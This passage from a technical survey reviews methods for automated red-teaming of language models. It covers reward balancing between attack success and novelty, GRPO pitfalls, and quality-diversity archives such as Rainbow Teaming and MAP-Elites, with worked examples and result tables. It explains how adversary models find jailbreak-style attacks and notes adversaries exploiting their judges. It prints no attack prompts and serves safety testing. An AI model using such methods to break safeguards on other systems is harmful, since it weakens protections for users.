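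Real runs oscillated similarly. *DiveR-CT* reports waves in the toxicity score, which the multiplier followed after a short delay. The paper suggests the waves are useful because each one acts as a small reset that lets the adversary look for new topics. It doesn't test this directly, but it does try three learning rates for the multiplier, which made little difference to the results.

In the main experiments, the adversary and the target both started from the same GPT-2 model tuned to follow instructions. Each run generated 512,000 attacks, and each method had three runs. To compare variety fairly, the researchers adjusted the curiosity method's weight on toxicity until its success rate roughly matched theirs:

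| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success and KL penalty only | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, weight 1.0 | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| *DiveR-CT*, requirement 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.4 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| *DiveR-CT*, requirement 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
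| Curiosity, weight 0.3 | 44% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| *DiveR-CT*, requirement 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The constraint gave more variety at every level of success, and the success rate stayed close to the required level. The second property is probably more useful in practice, because a developer can set the success rate directly instead of finding the weight that produces it.

Most of the gain in the Vendi score seems to come from the constraints rather than the nearest neighbours. At 69% success, a version that kept the constraints but compared each attack with the whole history scored 0.117, against 0.084 for the curiosity method and 0.123 for the full method. This is a little surprising, because a constraint with a settled multiplier is just a weighted sum, and the researchers had already tuned the weight in the sum. The gain may come from letting the multiplier move. *DiveR-CT*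 also turns the penalty for gibberish into a constraint, but undoing this only lowered the score to 0.120.

A requirement also reduces the incentive to exploit the judge. When the researchers rescored all the attacks with a second toxicity classifier, the adversary trained for success alone lost many of its apparent successes. *DiveR-CT* kept more of its successes than the curiosity method did at all three levels. Some incentive remains because the requirement applies to the average score. A reply scoring 0.96 still does more to meet it than one scoring 0.83. If the target is too robust for the adversary to reach the required level, the multiplier rises to its cap of 10, and success then heavily outweighs novelty.

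### Two faults inside a GRPO group

*DiveR-CT* uses an older update method than GRPO. GRPO scores each attack relative to the others in its group, which can make a novelty reward ineffective in two ways.

One fault arises when a program measures the variety of a whole group and pays every attack in it the same amount $V$. The group's mean then rises by the same amount, and the payment cancels:

$$(r_i+wV)-(\bar r+wV)=r_i-\bar r.$$

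The standard deviation doesn't change either, so the adversary learns the same thing as it would without the bonus, whatever the bonus's weight. Song and colleagues note this problem with their own measure of how widely a group of attacks spreads over strategies. They avoid it by rewarding each attack for its own contribution to the spread.

The other fault comes from adding rewards that vary by different amounts. Suppose that within a group, success has a standard deviation of 0.5 and novelty, measured by embedding distance, has a standard deviation of 0.02. At equal weights, differences in success are 25 times as large as differences in novelty, so novelty hardly matters. If novelty is instead a model's rating from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, it outweighs success three to one, even if most of the variation in the ratings is noise.

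The balance also shifts from group to group, and it shifts furthest when every attack fails. The differences in reward then come only from novelty, and standardising them gives

$$A_i=\frac{w(n_i-\bar n)}{w\,\sigma_n}=\frac{n_i-\bar n}{\sigma_n}.$$

When every attack in a group fails, the novelty weight cancels out, so however small it is, the adversary gets a full-strength update towards the most unusual failures. This could be a serious problem early in training. In Tava's runs, only 39% of groups initially contained both successes and failures, and since only about 4% of attacks worked, nearly all the other groups must have failed completely. With an ungated novelty reward, most groups would have trained the adversary on novelty alone. Gating the reward on success prevents this, because all failed attacks then earn zero. The weight also cancels out when every attack succeeds, but this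 is useful because the adversary learns to vary attacks that work.

Song and colleagues standardise each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{eff}}+0.7A_i^{\text{strat}}+0.21A_i^{\text{local}}+0.21A_i^{\text{global}}.$$

The four terms reward effectiveness, rare strategies, distance from other attacks in the group, and distance from earlier attacks. Each term is standardised separately, so its weight directly sets its size. But this can magnify trivial differences, since a group whose distances vary by only 0.002 would get the same spread of scores as one whose distances vary by 0.2. The method therefore never divides a distance reward by less than 0.01, which cuts the spread in the first group to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

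### Removing the gate

In the adversary of Song and colleagues, the gate is a threshold. GPT-4.1-mini rates how well the target's last reply matches the goal ($a$), how far it complies ($\kappa$) and how detailed it is ($\delta$), each from 0 to 1. The attack qualifies for diversity rewards if it has the right format and

$$\tfrac12\,a\,(\kappa+\delta)>0.45.$$

This gate differs from the one in the four-family example. The program standardises the diversity rewards over the qualifying attacks, so they average zero, raising the scores of unusual attacks and lowering those of ordinary ones by the same total. For example, suppose half of a group is effective, so that effective attacks score +1 and the others −1. An effective attack that is two standard deviations below average on all three diversity rewards then scores $1-2\times1.12=-1.24$, which is lower than the −1 for a failed attack.

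Song and colleagues tested variations of the design on 30 goals, with five attacks per goal against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Diversity is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal:

| Gate threshold | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Diversity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (no gate) | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |
| 0.3 | 62.7% | 93.3% | 0.270 |
| 0.45 (standard) | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| 0.6 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.268 |

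Removing the gate made the attacks more varied but lowered the success rate of a single attempt by 25 percentage points. ASR@5 fell much less, by two goals out of 30. A tester who makes several attempts at each goal might accept that trade-off.

Each row comes from one training run. With 150 attacks per row, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 11 points in ASR@1, and differences between training runs would add to that. Removing the gate lowers ASR@1 by more than this, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer 0.45 to 0.3.

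They also scaled all the diversity weights together. The adversary succeeded at least once on all 30 goals with the strategy weight at 0.25, on 28 at the standard 0.7, and on only 22 (73.3%) at 1.5. So even with the gate, too high a weight reduces success. In another comparison, with the strategy weight at 1.0, raising the weight on distance within the group from 0.3 to 0.4 cut ASR@1 from 53.3% to 36.0%. At 0.4, the attacks were as diverse as those in the run without a gate but succeeded less often.

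A moderate amount of novelty may even help. Removing the strategy reward lowered ASR@1 from 66.7% to 57.3%, and removing both distance rewards lowered it to 60.0%, though either drop could be due to chance. Still, an adversary that keeps trying other strategies could plausibly find better ones, as Hong and colleagues suggested for their harder task.

### Equal weights with different results

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an April 2026 study from NVIDIA, shows that summing diversity and success rewards without tuning their weights can have unpredictable results. Its adversary receives attack goals in plain language, including some that were absent from training. In some runs, the researchers added a diversity reward with the same weight as the success reward.

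In one configuration, the adversary, target and judge all started from Qwen3-8B, and training lasted one pass through the data. The diversity reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on new goals, and it made successful attacks more varied than those of the untrained model. The other configuration, which used Gemma-3-12b-it as the target and judge and trained for three passes, had performed best without the diversity reward. With the reward, training collapsed and the adversary almost never succeeded.

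The two configurations differ in target, judge and length of training, and each has one run, so the experiment can't identify the cause of the collapse. The researchers call it inexplicable and suggest that more tuning might fix it. Some features of the reward could be responsible. The reward increases with distance from a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model, so a new attack still counts as novel however often the adversary repeats it. It also works against the KL penalty, which penalizes the adversary for moving away from that same model. And since the reward doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds, groups in which every attack fails would still push the adversary towards unusual text.

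The imbalance between novelty and success may be greater than the nominal weights indicate. The main text lists the reward for success in the best configuration as 1.0, but the appendix on diversity lists it as 0.2. If the lower figure is right, a difference of only 0.2 in average similarity affected the total reward as much as a successful attack did.

### Changing the weight during training

A schedule changes the weight as training goes on. *PISmith* uses one for its entropy bonus. If $\bar r$ is the current success rate and $\tau$ a chosen threshold, the weight on entropy is

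$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{for }\bar r<\tau,$$

and it stays at $\beta_{\text{base}}$ once success reaches the threshold. The bonus is therefore strongest when almost every attack fails. A fixed bonus of that strength would be dangerous at this stage. With so few successes to learn from, the bonus would dominate the updates and make the adversary choose its words more and more randomly, until the attacks stopped making sense. So *PISmith* also switches the bonus off whenever entropy is above a cap, for example 0.5.

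A second part of the schedule multiplies the scores of successful attacks by up to 5 when successes are rare. If one attack in a group of ten succeeds and $\tau=0.4$, the schedule multiplies that attack's normal score of +3 by 4. The larger score helps the adversary learn from its first success, but it also pushes it harder towards that one attack, so the two parts of the schedule partly work against each other.

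Against a strongly defended target, ordinary GRPO stayed near zero success while *PISmith* kept improving, which supports using the schedule to get the search started. Once attacks work, the schedule reduces the pressure to explore. The multiplier in *DiveR-CT* instead increases that pressure when success exceeds the requirement, by lowering the weight on success so that novelty counts for more.

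Bullwinkel and colleagues tried an adaptive entropy bonus of the same form in their own 200-step training. It raised token entropy, but when they read the attacks, they found that variety had not meaningfully recovered. Aggressive settings made entropy explode. They conclude that the adversary needs a reward defined over strategies or meanings, since the success reward gives it no incentive to move towards an alternative strategy.

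### Exploring first and exploiting later

Another option is to train for novelty first and for success afterwards. On its own, this only delays convergence, so the method also needs a way to preserve variety during the second stage. If the first stage leaves the adversary spread evenly over the four families and the second rewards only success, the adversary drifts towards A just as it would from any other even start.

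Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, balance novelty against success with a KL penalty and a continuing novelty reward. Their first stage trains a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write prompts that differ from the rest of their batch in wording and meaning, without measuring toxicity. A paraphrasing model then rewrites the most novel prompts to add variety. In the second stage, the target answers each prompt several times, and the reward depends on the most toxic answer. The toxicity threshold rises during training, so the adversary earns some reward for mildly toxic answers early on but needs more toxic ones later.

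The KL penalty in the second stage compares the adversary with the model from the first stage, and it weakens over time. It also reverses the usual order of the two distributions. The usual penalty averages over the attacks the adversary writes, so a family that the adversary has abandoned contributes nothing. Lee and Lee average over the attacks that the reference model would write:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_k \pi_{\mathrm{ref},k}\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},k}}{\pi_k}.$$

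This grows without limit as the adversary abandons any family that the reference model uses. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ and the toy success rates, the best policy is

$$\pi_k=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},k}}{c-q_k},$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For an even reference and two weights, the two penalties give these shares:

| Penalty | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
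| Usual order | 0.1 | 70% | 26% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Reversed order | 0.1 | 70% | 18% | 7% | 4% |
| Usual order | 0.005 | about 100% | two in a billion | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Reversed order | 0.005 | 98% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

At a weight of 0.1, both penalties leave A with the same share, but the reversed penalty gives D about 15 times as many attacks. At 0.005, the reversed penalty still leaves D with about one attack in 440. This calculation covers only the choice of family, and Lee and Lee don't train on exactly this objective, but it suggests that the direction of the penalty matters when the aim is to keep generating rare attacks.

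To choose among saved versions of the adversary, they use the harmonic mean of diversity $D$ and toxicity $T$, $2DT/(D+T)$, which is low whenever either one is low. For the final comparison, they measure diversity by word overlap:

| Method | Diversity of wording | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Curiosity rewards | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| CALM | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| *ToxiPrompt* | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

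The two-stage adversary did better on both measures. The toxicity scores fell when Lee and Lee replayed the attacks on Qwen and Mistral targets, but the adversary still scored well above CALM.

The experiment doesn't show that separating the stages caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't train a single-stage adversary with all the same components. They did remove several components in turn, such as the paraphraser and the weakening of the KL penalty, and each removal made the results worse. The diversity score is also weak evidence of different strategies, because a paraphraser can reduce word overlap without changing how an attack works.

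### Tuning the pressure

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for setting these weights, but the experiments suggest a sensible one. Before comparing weights, a developer should log how much each reward varies within a group, after any standardising, to detect shared rewards that cancel out and noisy ones that dominate. The developer also needs a second judge and a second measure of variety that are not used in training, because an adversary can learn to exploit the ones that are.

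The main sweep is over the novelty weight. If the program standardises the rewards separately, reasonable values are 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. The runs at zero provide the baseline for measuring the effect of novelty. Every run should make the same number of queries to the target, and each weight needs at least three seeds. The developer can tune the gate's threshold later, once two or three weights look promising. If the program uses a constraint on success instead of a novelty weight, the developer sweeps the required success rate.

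The most informative plot shows each run as a point, with success on one axis and the variety of successful attacks on the same goal on the other. Both are measured on goals outside the training set. The developer can drop any run that another run beats on both axes. The choice among the rest depends on whether the developer would rather have more failures or more kinds of failure.

Reducing the plot to one number is risky because changing the embedding model used to measure diversity can reverse the ranking of the same two adversaries. Suppose one adversary has success 0.9 and diversity 0.2, and another has success 0.4 and diversity 0.3. The second has the higher harmonic mean, 0.34 against 0.33. If a different embedding model doubles both diversity scores, the first has the higher mean, 0.55 against 0.48.

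A second set of plots should track each run over time, because the final averages may not show when a problem began. Useful curves include success under both judges, the share of attacks that pass the gate, the share that use the most common strategy, and Tava's diversity retention. Early readings can be misleading, since in two of Tava's runs retention rose for several updates before it fell.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
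|---|---|---|
| Success holds or rises while retention falls below 0.75 | Too little pressure | Raise the novelty weight |
| One opening or strategy takes over the batch | Too little pressure, or a measure that misses strategy | Raise the weight, then check the measure |
| Novelty rises while success falls steadily | Too much pressure | Lower the weight or add a gate |
| Attacks become incoherent as token entropy climbs | Entropy bonus too strong | Cap the entropy or lower the bonus |
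| Hardly any group has two attacks that pass the gate | Gate too strict for this target | Lower the threshold |
| Success rises only under the training judge | Adversary exploiting the judge | Fix the judge, or require a level of success instead of maximising it |
| Novelty rises but the attacks still use one trick | Adversary exploiting the novelty measure | Change the measure |

Changing the weight won't solve the last problem, and a higher weight would probably make it worse. It is also the hardest to see in a plot. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it by reading the attacks, so in every sweep the developer should read a sample of attacks from each promising run. If the rewards are summed, the developer should also repeat at least part of the sweep after retraining the target, because the same weight then puts more pressure on novelty.

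## Keeping an archive of different failures

A novelty reward has to be weighed against success because a new attack from D competes with attacks from A for the same reward. An archive removes that competition by sorting attacks by kind and comparing each new attack only with earlier ones of the same kind. An attack from D that succeeds 5% of the time therefore stays in the archive unless a better one has been found in D.

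Most archives of attacks on language models descend from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described for problems such as designing robots. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features to vary, and the features divide all possible solutions into a grid of cells. For robots, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. Each cell holds at most one solution. The program puts some random solutions into their cells and then repeats four steps:

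1. Choose an occupied cell at random and take its solution as the parent.
2. Alter the parent at random to make a new solution.
3. Test the new solution to learn its performance and its features, which determine its cell.
4. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the occupant, which it then replaces.

### Five steps on a small grid

Suppose the grid has two risk categories (fraud and privacy) and three attack styles (role play, technical terms and hypotheticals). An attack's score is the judge's estimated probability that the target's reply is unsafe. The archive starts with a role-play attack on fraud that scores 0.6 and a technical attack on privacy that scores 0.1.

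| Step | Parent | Cell of the new attack | Its score | Occupant's score | Result |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | Fraud, role play | Privacy, role play | 0.3 | (empty) | Kept |
| 2 | Privacy, role play | Fraud, role play | 0.5 | 0.6 | Discarded |
| 3 | Fraud, role play | Fraud, hypothetical | 0.2 | (empty) | Kept |
| 4 | Privacy, technical | Privacy, hypothetical | 0.4 | (empty) | Kept |
| 5 | Privacy, hypothetical | Fraud, hypothetical | 0.7 | 0.2 | Kept |

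The archive now looks like this:

| | Role play | Technical terms | Hypothetical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 0.6 | (empty) | 0.7 |
| Privacy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The program discarded an attack that scored 0.5 and then kept one that scored 0.2. The best attack at the end descended from the worst attack at the start, which a search that kept only its strongest attacks would have discarded.

Mouret and Clune call such intermediate solutions stepping stones. When they used MAP-Elites to evolve small neural networks, they traced the ancestry of four solutions and found long paths through many parts of the grid. MAP-Elites also found better individual networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone, probably because the path to the best networks went through worse ones.

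Researchers usually describe an archive by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of cells that are filled, here 5 out of 6. The *QD-score* (for quality and diversity) is the sum of the scores, here 2.1. An archive can have high coverage but few failures, since an attack that scores 0.1 fills a cell as well as any other. Mouret and Clune note that a cell can be empty either because no solution fits it or because the search has failed to find one.

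### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to language models. Its grid has ten risk categories and ten attack styles, so it holds up to 100 attacks. The adversary is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that is prompted to rewrite attacks, without further training.

In each iteration, the program picks a parent attack uniformly at random from the archive and a cell for the new attack to fill, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. The adversary rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style. The program drops the result if it shares too many word sequences with the parent, as about 24% of rewrites do. Otherwise the target answers it. The judge, also Llama 2 70B, then decides whether this answer is more harmful than the target's answer to the cell's current attack. It repeats the comparison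 several times with the order of the answers swapped, and the attack that wins the majority stays in the cell.

Scores have a maximum, and comparing two replies avoids this limit. When Samvelyan and colleagues used a safety classifier's score instead, the scores soon reached the maximum and the archive almost stopped changing. The resulting attacks did better according to the classifier but worse according to GPT-4, so the search had probably exploited the classifier's mistakes. With the pairwise judge, the archive kept changing even after it was full of successful attacks.

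After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the archived attacks as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures aren't comparable with the success rates of trained adversaries, because they cover only the 100 attacks kept from tens of thousands of attempts. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. In a separate test on 100 specific harmful requests, attacks succeeded for 41 requests according to one classifier, but for only 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier.

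To test whether stepping stones help, the researchers tried one version that wrote every attack from scratch and another that altered attacks only within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method. The researchers also searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. The full method filled 97% of the cells in that search, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch.

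Removing the filter on similarity to the parent raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the average word overlap between attacks (SelfBLEU) from 0.42 to 0.79, because the adversary reused a few highly effective attacks in many cells. An attack can fit several categories at once, so 100 differently labelled cells may not contain 100 different attacks. The filter only partly prevents this repetition, because it measures only wording and compares each attack with its parent but not with the other attacks in the archive.

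Samvelyan and colleagues also used 12 archives to train Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse. The attack success rate on three held-out archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But a new search against the retrained model still filled the grid with attacks, and 39% of them worked. The 39% figure is the better measure of the repair, since the held-out attacks came from the same search against the old model as the training attacks. Samvelyan (2024) writes in a doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that developers used the method to test and improve Meta's Llama 3 models.

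### Attacks in the wrong cell

MAP-Elites generates a solution and then classifies it to decide which cell of the archive it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and assumes that the adversary has followed instructions to write an attack that fits it. This avoids the need for a classifier, which could be wrong, but an attack with no role play may end up in a role-play cell.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* checked this on a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles by classifying attacks after they were written. It also trained four adversaries of its own, each responsible for some of the styles. During training, the program names a cell and the adversary writes an attack for it. The reward multiplies the probability that the reply is unsafe by the probabilities that it falls in the right risk category and that the attack has the right style, so an attack that misses its cell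 earns little. Here is the coverage against three targets:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Adversary before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| The same, trained on success with a KL penalty | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training on success narrowed the adversary's attacks on all three targets, as the argument about convergence predicts. Rewarding attacks for landing in named cells reversed the narrowing. GPT-4.1 labelled the attack styles in both training and testing, which favours the new method, but the method stayed ahead when another model relabelled them, and its QD-scores fell by only 2% to 10%. The failures in the filled cells are less impressive than the coverage. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the average score per filled cell (the QD-score divided by the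 number of filled cells) was about 0.69 for the new method and 0.52 for Rainbow Teaming.

Rainbow Teaming's poor results here may not be entirely due to the method itself. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld their rewriting instructions to prevent misuse, so other researchers have had to write their own. Results from these later versions vary widely. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), for example, reports success rates of 18%, 16%, 71% and 0% on four targets.

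### More attacks, strategies and species

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of attacks. It keeps every attack that a classifier scores above 0.6 instead of comparing attacks in pairs, so testing 20 rewrites per iteration takes little compute. Against Ministral-8B, the archive ended with 10,418 attacks instead of 100, but that difference mostly reflects the storage rule, since the original grid can't hold more than 100.

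A fairer comparison takes only the best attack from each cell. On one set of starting requests, 96% of these attacks worked against Ministral-8B, compared with 54% for the researchers' version of Rainbow Teaming. The two methods' attacks were about equally varied in wording. RainbowPlus ran faster on two of the four targets and slower on the other two. Some of the higher success rate could come from exploiting the judge, because the classifier that measured success was a larger model from the same family as the one that guided the search. RainbowPlus also removes the competition within a cell, so variations on one idea can fill it.

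*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) moved the search from texts to strategies. Each solution is a short description that names a strategy, a way of encoding the text and a few optional parts, and templates turn it into a prompt. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges. The search filled 36 cells, with no new ones after about the 20th of 30 generations. Many of the others may be unreachable, because the templates probably allow little variation in an attack's length once its strategy and encoding are fixed.

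Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy's best score was 0.4, which meant an ambiguous reply. An attack must score higher than the one already in its place in the archive to replace it, so equal scores gave the search no way to improve. Mitra sees this as a strength of the target's style of refusing, but the judge is a simple program that looks for refusal phrases, and it misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 replies. A judge that compared replies in pairs might have found differences between them. All the attacks also used the same placeholder request, which named no specific harm, so the results are weak evidence about what the targets would reveal.

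*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces the grid with *species*, which are groups of similar attacks that the program forms as the search goes on. The program usually picks parents from within one species. It freezes a species that has gone seven generations without improving, and when the whole search stalls, it combines attacks from several species.

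They compared two ways of forming species. In one, a species contains the attacks within a fixed distance of its best member. The other links any two attacks that are close enough and treats each linked cluster as a species. Linking can form long chains in which the first and last attacks have little in common. They also tried two measures of distance, one based on embeddings and one based on whether a language model classifies the two texts as implying each other.

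The choice of measure strongly affected how the linking method grouped attacks. In a collection of 3,139 attacks, it put 1.7% of species members with attacks on a different topic when it used embeddings, and 80.6% when it used implication. Each combination of method and measure then had ten runs of 2,000 attacks. The linking method reached a median score of 0.80 for the 50 best attacks with either measure, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 for the fixed-distance method and 0.60 for a search without species. However, the 95% intervals for the difference between the linking and fixed-distance methods include zero for both measures.

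The negative results are clearer. The best attacks became less varied during the search in every set-up, and neither way of forming species consistently slowed this loss of variety. With linking and implication, a typical run ended with two species, one of which held 99.5% of the attacks assigned to a species. The run's best attacks still scored as well as any. The number of species is therefore a poor guide to success or variety. Using embeddings did keep the strongest species spread over more topics. In the top range of scores, 21 species covered 20 topics, although different topics need not mean different ways of attacking.

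### Choosing where to search next

MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly, so it spends as much effort on a cell that has produced nothing new for a long time as on one that keeps producing improvements. Rainbow Teaming's preference for weak cells is an alternative. A simple rule of this type aims at cell $z$, whose attack scores $F(z)$, with probability

$$P(z)\propto e^{-F(z)/t}.$$

With $t=0.1$, the temperature that Samvelyan and colleagues used, and a score of zero for the empty cell, 69% of the next attacks in the six-cell grid above would go to the empty cell and 26% to the cell for technical attacks on privacy. The other four cells would share 5%. This is efficient if attacks in the low-scoring cells can be improved, but if the target has no weakness there, most of the attempts are wasted.

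A search can learn which cells are worth the effort by treating the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *Monte Carlo Elites*, treat each parent as a machine that pays out when one of its offspring enters the archive. If parent $i$ has been chosen $n_i$ times out of $N$ and $w_i$ of its offspring got in, the program picks the parent with the highest value of

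$$U_i=\frac{w_i}{n_i}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}.$$

The first term is the parent's record so far, and the second is a count bonus with a logarithm in its numerator. This is called an upper-confidence rule because their sum is an optimistic estimate of the payout.

For example, after 100 choices, a parent with 8 surviving offspring from 40 attempts has a value of $0.20+0.24=0.44$. A parent with no surviving offspring from 4 attempts has a value of 0.76, so the program tries it next. If this second parent keeps failing, its value drops below the first parent's after about eight more attempts. On a standard mathematical test function and a simulated robot arm, every version of the rule that Sfikas and colleagues tried beat uniform choice, including versions with only one of the two terms. The full rule balanced quality and diversity best. Whether these results carry over to attacks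 on language models is uncertain.

The rewards also change as the archive fills. A parent that produced many new entries early on may have filled all the cells within its reach, a problem that *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (2020) notes for a similar rule. The *curiosity score* in *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) adapts by rising whenever an offspring enters the archive and falling whenever one doesn't, so the search leaves a parent that stops producing new entries.

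The bandit's reward probably matters more than its selection rule. In *Red-Bandit* (2025), the arms are attack styles and the reward is attack success, so with enough queries the program converges on the most successful style. The bandit's choices help diagnose the target model, but in the four-family example it would settle on A. If the bandit is instead rewarded for additions to the archive, another attack in A brings no reward unless it beats the one already stored there.

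Too little exploration can hurt a search even when success is its only aim. *RedTWIZ* (2025) compared several rules for choosing among attack strategies. One rule usually picked the best strategy so far, with a 30% chance of a random choice. It tried one strategy only seven times, with four successes. The other three rules tried the same strategy between 27 and 36 times, with success rates above 80%. Unlucky early failures probably led the first rule to favor other strategies.

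*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) rewards success but blocks each successful combination of request and tactics from reuse. There are more than 8 trillion combinations, so the program scores a random 500 at a time. The block forces the program to try a different combination, but the new one may be only slightly different, because the program generalises from successes to similar combinations.

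### Coverage inside the network

The archives above sort attacks by their text or by the target's reply. Testers of image classifiers and other neural networks have instead used the target's internal activity. They borrowed the idea from software testing, where a tool keeps an input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached. Nearly every input to a neural network runs the same code, so *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

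DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input so that they disagree and new neurons become active. The disagreement signals an error even if no one has labeled the input. TensorFuzz, a tool from 2018, works more like an archive. It alters stored inputs at random and keeps a new one if the activity it causes is far from any seen before.

Neuron activation is a crude measure of what a network has been tested on. If one input activates the first two of three neurons and another activates the third, coverage is 100%, although the inputs have produced only two of the eight possible on-off patterns. Later measures divide each neuron's range of values into sections or count values outside the range seen in training.

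The larger problem is that a test can produce new activity without exposing a new fault. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measured the correlation between several kinds of coverage and the number of faults a test set exposed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *D-Score* (2023), which summarises earlier evaluations, reports that higher neuron coverage went with fewer detected defects and with inputs that were less natural. This makes sense if strange inputs are the easiest way to activate unused neurons.

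One result points the other way. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that coverage-driven testing uncovers fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient of the network's error. But retraining networks with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found. The two searches therefore seem to find different kinds of defect, which counting defects would not reveal.

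### Failures that nobody named

The main objection to a grid is that it finds only the kinds of failure its designer thought of. Samvelyan and colleagues concede that their categories are fixed in advance and suggest discovering them automatically as future work. The search can even find a new kind of failure and then lose it. If an attack of an unforeseen kind scores 0.5 and the classifier puts it under role play, where the current occupant scores 0.9, the program discards the new attack. RainbowPlus would keep an unforeseen attack that scored above 0.6, but would file it among hundreds of other role-play attacks.

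Each feature a designer adds to the grid multiplies the number of cells. Two more features with ten values each would turn Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells into 10,000. If each of 2,000 iterations tests 16 attacks, that leaves about three attempts per cell. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) address this with a version of MAP-Elites that divides the space into a chosen number of regions, however many features there are. This keeps the archive small, but the designer still has to choose the features.

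Some features don't describe a kind of failure. Samvelyan's thesis tests a program that plays video-game football. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and searches each one for situations the program handles badly. One of the failures it found involved the offside rule, which isn't among the features. For language models, few features are this neutral. Prompt length is one, but it reveals little about how an attack works.

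Species and neuron coverage avoid named categories, but each relies on a measure that may have little to do with failures. A list of categories that grows during the search is more promising. *AutoRedTeamer* uses a growing library of attack methods, and *PIPETTE* adds strategies to its dictionary from attacks that succeed. Both still depend on a language model to identify what is new.

The objection is therefore right that a full grid doesn't prove every kind of failure has been found, since a target may have failures that fit none of the grid's categories. It is a weaker argument for searching without a grid. An adversary rewarded only for success isn't limited by categories, but it tends to abandon even the kinds of attack it can already produce. If the designer lists D, the archive keeps a cell for it, and a rule that favours weak cells keeps directing the search there.

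## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Proportional sampling trains the adversary to draw each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to look for the attacks with the highest reward. An attack with half the reward of another should then appear half as often instead of disappearing. This method needs no grid cells, whereas an archive protects a rare kind of attack only if its grid has a cell for it.

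In the four-family example, take each family's success rate as its reward. The rates add up to 1.45, so A gets 0.6/1.45, or 41% of the attacks, and B, C and D get 34%, 21% and 3%. This adversary succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 60% for one that uses only A. A *temperature* $T$ adjusts the balance:

$$p_k=\frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}.$$

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Success rate | Chance of finding D's failure in 100 attacks |
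|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Infinite | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.36 | 72% |
| 1 | 41% | 34% | 21% | 3% | 0.48 | 16% |
| 0.5 (rewards squared) | 51% | 36% | 13% | 0.4% | 0.52 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 0.59 | almost 0 |

Lowering the temperature raises the success rate, but the rarest failures soon drop out of reach.

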